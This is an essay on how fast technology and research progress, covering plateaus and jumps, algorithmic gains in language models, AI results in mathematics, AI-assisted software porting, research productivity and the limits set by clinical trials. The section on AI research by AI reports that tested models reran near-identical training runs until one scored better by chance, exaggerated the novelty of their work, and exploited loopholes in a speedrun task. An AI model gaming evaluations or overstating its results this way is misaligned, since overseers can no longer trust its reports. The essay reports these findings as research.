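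Both studies measured the cost of making an existing product, which is where small improvements are likely to matter most. They show where the savings appeared, but not what would have happened without the major changes. Someone had to build a cracking process before anyone could improve it, and Hollander thought that minor changes would run out without an occasional major one.

### Plateaus and sudden jumps

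If improvements to a design do run out, progress should come in spurts with pauses between them. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the research group AI Impacts looked at 11 long data series, from the spans of bridges to the fuel efficiency of tractors. They contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. For example, lasers raised the record for light intensity by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and then the record did not rise for 19 years.

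In this informal survey, AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and two of the 18, both in particle accelerators, were slowdowns rather than stops. Several others, including those for tractors and for the highest altitude people have reached, were still going on when the data ended, so their full length is unknown. A plateau also doesn't prove that engineers had run out of ideas. AI Impacts suggests that they may have perfected one basic design and needed another, or that cheap fuel, war or regulation may have removed the reason to keep improving.

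AI Impacts has also looked for sudden jumps. It measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump in years = (new record − record expected from the trend) / (usual gain per year)

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends and measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the longest bridge had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new one exceeded the trend by 500 metres, the jump would be worth 100 years. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 had at least one worth a century or more. There were 88 jumps in total, 39 of them worth a century or more.

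Those totals include doubtful cases, such as jumps in trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted only clear breaks from an earlier trend. She found ten that each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five more that equaled between ten and a hundred years. The larger ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

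Neither count shows how common jumps are across technology. AI Impacts (2015) says it chose trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so its frequency is at best a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category, though readers disputed its method.

A record can also jump without a leap in knowledge. Two of Grace's ten events are the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge in New York. Engineers already knew how to build iron ships and suspension bridges, and someone paid for much larger ones. The atomic bomb is closer to the popular idea of a breakthrough, since it released energy in a way that no earlier explosive had. But this sudden increase in explosive power followed half a century of gradual research on radioactivity.

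### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Much of the dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is about this difference between gradual research and sudden effects. In 2008 they debated whether AI would improve gradually across the world or whether one project might leap far ahead of the rest. Hanson thinks a leap is unlikely. In his view, most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones, and no single team is likely to make enough of them.

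In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), Hanson used citations as a rough measure of how much each research paper contributes. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues had found in 2008 that citations are distributed in almost the same way in every field, once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. Hanson inferred that AI research is probably no more dependent on rare, large advances than other research. On the curve that Radicchi and colleagues fitted, about an eighth of the papers receive half of the citations. But in a field with thousands of papers, that eighth is hundreds of papers by many different teams.

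Yudkowsky replies that small advances can have sudden effects. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer was much like the one below it, but with the 57th, each generation of neutrons became slightly larger than the last, and the chain reaction could sustain itself. Yudkowsky argues that AI could pass a similar threshold once its own contributions to research lead to further improvements. He also points out that human brains follow much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, though they are several times larger, and that only humans have built reactors.

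In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a few general ideas can outdo a large stock of accumulated knowledge. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with a simpler design than its predecessors and no records of human games. After three days, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that a system able to do most human work would need many more tools.

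Yudkowsky's examples show that gradual inputs can produce an abrupt result, but they don't show that AI research has a threshold where this would happen. Fermi could calculate roughly when his reactor's chain reaction would become self-sustaining, and nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. Hanson's evidence relies on citations, which measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper. That attention may have little to do with how much the paper improves a working system.

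### Two large changes in language models

A more direct test is to measure the improvements themselves. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better methods cut the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out whether that gain came from many changes or a few.

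They defined the gain from a new method as a function *f*. If the old method needs an amount of computing *C* to reach some level of performance, the new one needs

*C* / *f*(*C*)

The gain from an improvement can differ between small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

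They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that the ratio was about 77 at the amounts of computing developers used in 2017. Almost none of the later refinements to the Transformer gave larger gains at larger sizes.

One other change did. Developers have to divide their computing between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger models too strongly, and a study in 2022 found that the two should grow in proportion. Extrapolated to the computing levels of 2023, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined come to a factor of 3,360. The move to the Transformer accounts for 352 of this and the better division of computing for 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. These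 factors multiply, so the share of the two large changes has to be worked out with logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, which is very different from what Hollander and Enos found.

The figure depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the leading models of 2023 had thousands of times as many. The total of 3,360 is also well short of 22,000, partly because Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements they could not measure reliably, such as better training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also considered gains that grow with scale, but judged them negligible. It drew on the published results of many different models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared methods under controlled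 conditions. Their experiments provide better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with model size than of how large that advantage eventually becomes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of the finding to show why it matters. Let *A* be the quality of the available algorithms and *T* the amount of training computing. If capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

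then better algorithms add nothing once *A* exceeds *T*. AI that invented excellent training methods would still have to wait for more computing before they paid off. But the same work suggests another reading, which is that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because they expected to have more computing every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for, and found, methods that helped small models more.

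The Transformer also built on earlier work. Its central mechanism, attention, dates from 2014, and the connections that let researchers train very deep networks date from 2015. The Transformer could count as one more increment in a series of ideas, though people who judge advances by their effect would call it the largest of the decade.

### The critical path

However large the steps are, their order can limit how fast a project moves. Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years of work, including a chain of 20 steps that take a year each and can't begin until the previous one is finished. Planners call the longest such chain the critical path. If *W* is the total work, *N* the number of people and *L* the length of the critical path, the duration *T* satisfies

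*T* ≥ max(*W* / *N*, *L*)

The table gives the shortest possible duration for different numbers of people, assuming that they can divide the remaining work perfectly.

| People | Each step takes a year | All work runs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 50 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 20 years | 2 years |

Fifty people could at best finish in 20 years, and another 950 would not save a day. Making every step ten times faster cuts the time to 2 years. This matters for AI because it could add workers and also speed up each piece of work, and only the greater speed shortens the critical path. The speed has to reach every step, though. If two of the 20 steps still take a year each, perhaps because they involve a physical experiment, the project takes

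2 + 18 × 0.1 = 3.8 years

and no amount of speed in the other 18 steps can bring it below 2.

Some inventions clearly have to wait for others. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Such coincidences make sense if an invention becomes possible only once its prerequisites exist, and several people then notice. The history of mRNA vaccines fits this explanation too, since even a large effort to develop them in 1985 would have lacked basic knowledge of how cells detect foreign RNA.

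But the order in which steps happened doesn't show which ones had to wait for others. Virtual machines took 42 years to get from IBM's plan to Amazon's rental service, and only about 14 of those years were spent on hard technical problems. People can also change the order, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did when they overlapped trial phases. A long lag therefore reveals little about how long the necessary steps took, and some of the ingredients may have sat unused for years.

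### AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether people have to supply the steps, because it needs no laboratory, factory or customers. In 2026 AI supplied many of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than people had resolved from 1992 to 2025. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) relays a count for the top 300, in which people working without AI resolved only seven of the 95 problems resolved in 2026.

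The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. On 6 October, OpenAI had already released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took roughly three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases.

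In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI's results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, so the claim about counterexamples was soon out of date. The claim about known techniques is harder to dismiss. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Finding a new use for a known technique can evidently take a good deal of invention, and Sauer describes much of human mathematics as the skilful reuse of a few tricks.

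These results are strong evidence that AI can invent where the question is precise and a valid answer is recognisable, because proving an open conjecture takes an argument that nobody had found. However, people still chose most of the problems, and the 4,000 problems on the list are separate, so hardly any solution had to wait for another. The list is therefore better evidence of AI's ability to take many separate steps than of how fast it could get through a long chain of them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of that speed, since the proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph.

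The new theorems have not yet led to new products. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. He expected practical uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas, or if people left that to AI too.

The change was also abrupt. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) could say only that mathematical discovery had probably sped up and that the effect was hard to measure. By AI Impacts' measure, the six months djbinder counted brought more than thirty years of progress at the earlier rate, although through many separate results rather than one event. The models had improved in stages. A few years earlier they could not reliably multiply numbers, and in 2025 they reached the level of the best school-age competitors. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a series of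 improvements can have a sudden effect once it passes a threshold. It doesn't support his further claim about AI that improves itself, because people were still directing the models' development.

### Rewriting Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript software, is an example of fast execution with little invention. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

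Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he had an interest in the outcome. But according to Willison (2026), Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The work still had a critical path. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on rules for translating Zig into Rust, then tested the process on three files. An early attempt at the full translation failed within minutes because copies of Claude kept undoing one another's changes. After Sumner fixed that, 64 copies at a time translated 1,448 files, while other copies checked each change for errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing the errors the compiler found took another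 twelve hours. Claude then had to get the program working and passing its tests. The stages came in much the same order as for a human team, but each was far shorter, and many copies could work on a stage in parallel.

Claude did not have to decide how Bun should behave, because the old program already specified that in full. Sumner and the other developers had spent five years on those decisions. A test suite with a million checks could also detect most departures from the old program's behavior. The port is good evidence that AI can save a project a year of implementation work if someone has already defined the result and built a way to check it.

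### AI research by AI

Inventing a better way to train AI is harder to specify and check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

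Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work, so people had to check every result.

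Execution was a problem as well as a lack of ideas. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still failed to match it. Astra scored best by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Carrying out research is evidently harder for AI than porting a program, because a failed experiment doesn't show whether the idea or the implementation was at fault.

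The test covers only one technique, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because SDPO is a published success. Many human teams with the same resources would also have failed to find anything as good. AI has done better on a narrower problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* asked models to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Fable 5 achieved the best result but also exploited loopholes in the task.

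AI companies describe their own experience more favourably. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This is compatible with Owen and Bye's result if most daily laboratory work is running, adjusting and combining known methods.

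If language models improve as oil refineries did, mostly through small improvements, an AI that could make only small improvements would still supply most of the gains. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains came from two large changes and from the growth in computing that made them valuable, faster work on small improvements would add much less. It might still bring the next large change sooner, since the Transformer combined parts that other researchers had developed in the three years before it.

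## Why each advance can take more research than the last

Faster research brings the next advance sooner, unless that advance also needs much more research than the last one did. Economists study this through research productivity, the rate of progress obtained per unit of research effort:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / research effort

Suppose 100 researchers once improved a machine by 5% a year, and it now takes 200 to achieve the same 5%. The machine is still improving at the same rate, but research productivity has halved.

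### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). For most fields, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. If a growing field has to recruit less able people, it should pay them less, so they count for less in the total. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, has the same headline result for computer chips.

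That result concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. The doubling continued from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort of chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold over the same period. If progress was steady, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971. The estimated rise in research effort falls to 8-fold if it includes only the share of each firm's work related to semiconductors, judging by its patents, and grows to 26-fold with a broader count.

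For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth in American yields with spending on better seeds, and then with a wider total that included research on pests and weeds. For medicine, they estimated the years of life saved by the fall in deaths from a disease, and measured research effort by the number of scientific papers about it. A narrower measure counted only papers on clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
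|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (it rose) |
| Cancer, all papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
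| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The medical figures are the weakest evidence, because researchers may publish more papers for the same amount of work, and a trial published in 2005 may save most of its lives after 2006. A field can also get easier for a while before it gets harder. Research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial to just over one.

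The last row uses total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. On that measure, American research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth fell by less than half, because the country kept putting more effort into research.

### The burden of knowledge

One reason for the decline may be that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Every inventor starts with almost no knowledge and learns slowly. As a field grows, its inventors must either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues for other expertise.

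The microprocessor is an example of the second option. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these effects in American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999, and it rose in all 36 technical categories. Inventors' average age at their first patent increased by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

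Across fields, patents that built on more earlier patents tended to have bigger teams and more specialised inventors, but inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones's explanation is that fewer people would choose a field that required much more training for the same income, so inventors in difficult fields keep their training to the usual length by learning a narrower part of the subject.

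The evidence is incomplete because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. Teams may also have grown because it became easier to work with people elsewhere. But the burden of knowledge would explain why training more researchers yields less than it used to. The burden would also be smaller for AI, since a developer can copy a trained model without training each copy.

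### Eroom's law

Drug development has the most famous decline of all. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold after inflation. They called the pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, and proposed four main causes:

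- **Better than the Beatles:** A new drug has to improve on every good drug already available, many of them now cheap. Songwriters would have the same problem if the Beatles' records were free and nobody ever tired of them.
- **The cautious regulator:** Regulators tighten their rules after a safety failure and rarely loosen them again, which makes trials longer and more expensive.
- **Throwing money at it:** Companies hire more people and spend more in the hope of beating their rivals, often with little to show for it.
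- **Brute force:** Companies came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, and overestimated how well this predicts what will work in a patient.

Only the first cause resembles ideas getting harder to find, and even there the difficulty comes from how good the existing drugs are. The others involve regulation, management and research methods, which people could in principle change.

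The decline has also partly reversed. Bloom and colleagues found that new drugs per unit of research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014, when they were 5-fold below the 1970 level. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell also co-wrote, dates the turn to about 2010 and attributes it to better evidence about which biological targets matter, among other things. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, up from 21 in 2010, though companies also spent more on research.

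Counting drugs ignores how much good each one does. A treatment for a disease that affects a few hundred people counts as much as one that prevents millions of heart attacks. Part of the recovery comes from a shift towards rare diseases and cancers, where a new drug often has less competition and needs smaller trials. Patients with those diseases benefit, but the count may overstate the improvement in research as a whole.

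### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues change the definition between fields, because in medicine they count additional years of life rather than percentage gains.

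Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that they study percentage growth because rising living standards depend on it. They concede in their original paper that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. They have the better case on that narrower question. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that doubling the number of transistors took no more researchers in 2014 than in 1971. But they also show that the 18-fold figure could be much too high if talented engineers had moved to software. A forecast depends more on the effort needed for the next doubling than on the number of ideas in it.

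Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new fields. An OECD chapter discussing this argument gives the example of inventing cars instead of breeding faster horses. Each technology might get harder to improve while new ones keep research as a whole as productive as ever. This wouldn't show up in studies of chips or corn alone, so Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across the whole economy.

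But TFP is a poor measure of invention. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. TFP also leaves out most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. These faults are serious, but even if the official figures left out nine-tenths of all progress in the 2000s and none in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen about fourfold.

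### Patents and productivity

More recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) accepted that growth has become harder to achieve but disputed the reason. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025, they ask how many ideas firms get from their research, and then how much growth firms get from those ideas, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. They count ideas using patents, which they match to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

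The first step, turning R&D into patents, does not seem to have become harder, since patents per dollar of R&D rose. Within a given firm, a 10% increase in R&D spending went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more near the end. Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at publicly listed companies, whose patents per dollar did fall and whose share of all patents was shrinking.

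More patents don't necessarily mean more good ideas, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. An early version of their study found that breakthroughs per dollar had tripled since 1977, according to a 2025 essay in Asterisk. Ordinary patents per dollar rose by 50%, according to the same essay, but the data vary too much to be sure of any increase. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a separate study of American manufacturers, found that an extra dollar of research had become much more valuable to the firm that spent it. It also found signs that the results went out of date faster, as rivals overtook them.

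The second step has not obviously weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not predict declined, especially after 2002. Asterisk attributes this to markets, where less productive firms have kept customers that better ones should have won. If so, much of the problem is in diffusion, which more research would not fix.

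Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could have become harder to find. Their results may also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. In Fort and colleagues' data, a firm's productivity growth is associated with the *percentage* growth of its patents. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to grow its stock by 10%, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100. Each new patent could therefore be as easy to obtain as ever, even as the same rate of productivity growth required more and more of them.

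This criticism applies less to the findings for single technologies than to the finding for the economy. Customers or competition may have affected how much firms spent on chip research, but a transistor count does not depend on how well markets reward inventors.

### What ten times the effort would do

Falling research productivity might seem to show that progress must slow down. Whether it does depends on how fast effort grows, and a simple model makes the relationship exact. Let *A* be the level of a technology and *S* the research effort:

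growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *α* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *β* measures how quickly further growth gets harder as the technology improves, and *λ* measures how much adding researchers at a given time raises growth. Doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate if *λ* is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.

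Bloom and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and estimated *β* by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology grew. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so *β* is 7/35, or 0.2. For the American economy, the corresponding figures are about 5% and 1.5%, so *β* is more than 3.

At constant research effort, each doubling of *A* takes 2^*β* times as long as the one before, which is about 1.15 times for chips and at least 8 times for the economy. So although chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, they are the field in which difficulty rose least for a given amount of progress. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much and made so much progress.

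To find how long it takes to raise a technology from level *A*₀ to level *A*₁ at constant effort, one solves the growth equation for time:

*T* = (*A*₁^*β* − *A*₀^*β*) / (*α* × *β* × *S*^*λ*)

Effort appears only in *S*^*λ*, so ten times the effort divides the time needed to reach any given level by 10^*λ*. The work takes a tenth of the time if *λ* = 1, and about a third (1/√10) if *λ* = 0.5. A high *β* makes the work take longer but does not change the proportion of time that extra effort saves. The table applies this to a goal that would take 30 years at today's effort.

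| Value of *λ* | Ten times the effort | A hundred times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 5.3 years | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 9.5 years | 3 years |

Bloom and colleagues note that economists have not agreed on a value for *λ*, and that a sudden increase in effort probably causes more duplication than a gradual one. Fort and colleagues found that 10% more spending went with 4.8% more patents, which would correspond to a *λ* of about 0.5. But their result describes individual firms and does not establish cause and effect. Copies of the same AI model might duplicate one another's work more than people do. In Epoch AI's test, for example, models repeated nearly identical training runs.

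A single increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose *β* is 3, *λ* is 1 and the economy's technology is improving by 1.5% a year when research effort rises tenfold and stays there. Growth jumps to 15% a year, then falls as the remaining problems get harder, and is back to 1.5% after 20 years. By then *A* has a little more than doubled, which would have taken about 51 years at a steady 1.5%. With the *β* for chips, the technology would improve 100,000-fold before growth returned to its old rate.

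Lasting acceleration needs effort that keeps growing faster. In the long run, the model gives

growth rate of *A* = *λ* × (growth rate of *S*) / *β*

With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3, research effort that grows by 4.5% a year supports growth of 1.5%, close to the historical American rate. Effort that grew by 30% a year would support 10%. The number of trained researchers cannot grow that fast for long, but AI might expand research effort at that rate if it can do most research tasks. The model assumes that more effort can replace time at every step, which is not true of a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years. Harder ideas slow progress when effort stays constant, but progress could still accelerate if AI multiplies the effort.

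## How experiments and clinical trials limit the pace

Some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many people or copies of an AI system work on it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based an argument on this in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by itself.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders custom-made proteins by courier and has working nanotechnology within days. He accepted that such an AI was possible, perhaps well before 2045, and that it would speed up science. But he argued that no one could discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days,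 months or years. He thought simulations don't remove the problem, because researchers still have to check a simulated cell against a real one.

Kelly is clearly right that reasoning can't supply every missing measurement. His suggestion that scientists have already learned most of what they can from existing data is less convincing. What Is Future's *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people have often had everything they needed for an invention for centuries without making it. For example, they had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. Some of these delays may have had other causes, such as poor glass. But a more intelligent researcher could plausibly learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them.

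### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described similar limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) but reached a far more optimistic conclusion. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when the number of machines stays the same. Amodei asks the same question about extra intelligence, and lists five things that limit the answer:

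- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and equipment work at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
- missing data, as in particle physics, which has many theories but few measurements that could decide between them;
- complexity, since no one can predict a chaotic system very far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
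- the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks AI could gradually find ways around several of these limits, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He guesses that AI would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei bases this estimate on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR or genome sequencing, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He also argues that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so AI could work on such discoveries in parallel.

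He does not expect a hundredfold acceleration, because experiments take time and some have to be done in sequence. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The two rates are similar, but the second leaves much less time for the critical path, the experiments that have to follow one another.

CRISPR is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but an experiment confirmed only in 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone knew what CRISPR did, and turning it into a programmable tool took five more years. The work on immune reactions to mRNA fits his argument better, since it used ordinary laboratory methods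 and was held back mainly by a lack of support.

More intelligence would not directly shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, even if Amodei is too cautious about how intelligent AI will become, as some readers think. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume AI will remain only slightly more intelligent than the best people for years. Amodei answers that AI will probably help build better AI, but that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

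### How long trials take, and how often they fail

The median drug took 10 years to get through clinical development in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an IQVIA executive gives the figure as 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. These swings probably depend partly on which drugs happened to finish each year, but the figures show no sign that AI has made trials shorter overall.

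Much of this time has nothing to do with biology. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. IQVIA sells services meant to reduce such delays, so it has a reason to emphasise them, but a company still deciding whether to start its next trial is not waiting on a biological process.

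Most drugs that enter trials fail. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023 as 47% for Phase I, 28% for Phase II, 55% for Phase III and 92% for the regulator's review. Multiplying them gives the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market:

0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067

Companies start about 15 drugs for every one that succeeds. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a successful drug cost an average of $173 million from 2000 to 2018, or $516 million including failures. Adding the cost of capital (the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited) raised the total to $879 million. By this estimate, tying up money for years costs slightly more than the failures do.

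*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimates a median full cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019. A few extremely expensive drugs raised the mean.

A simple example shows what faster discovery can do. Suppose a treatment takes 5 years to discover and 7 years to test.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
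| None | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Trials twice as fast | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

If a drug takes five years to discover and seven years to test in clinical trials, making discovery ten times faster saves 4.5 years, only one year more than halving the length of the trials. Any further speedup in discovery could save at most another six months.

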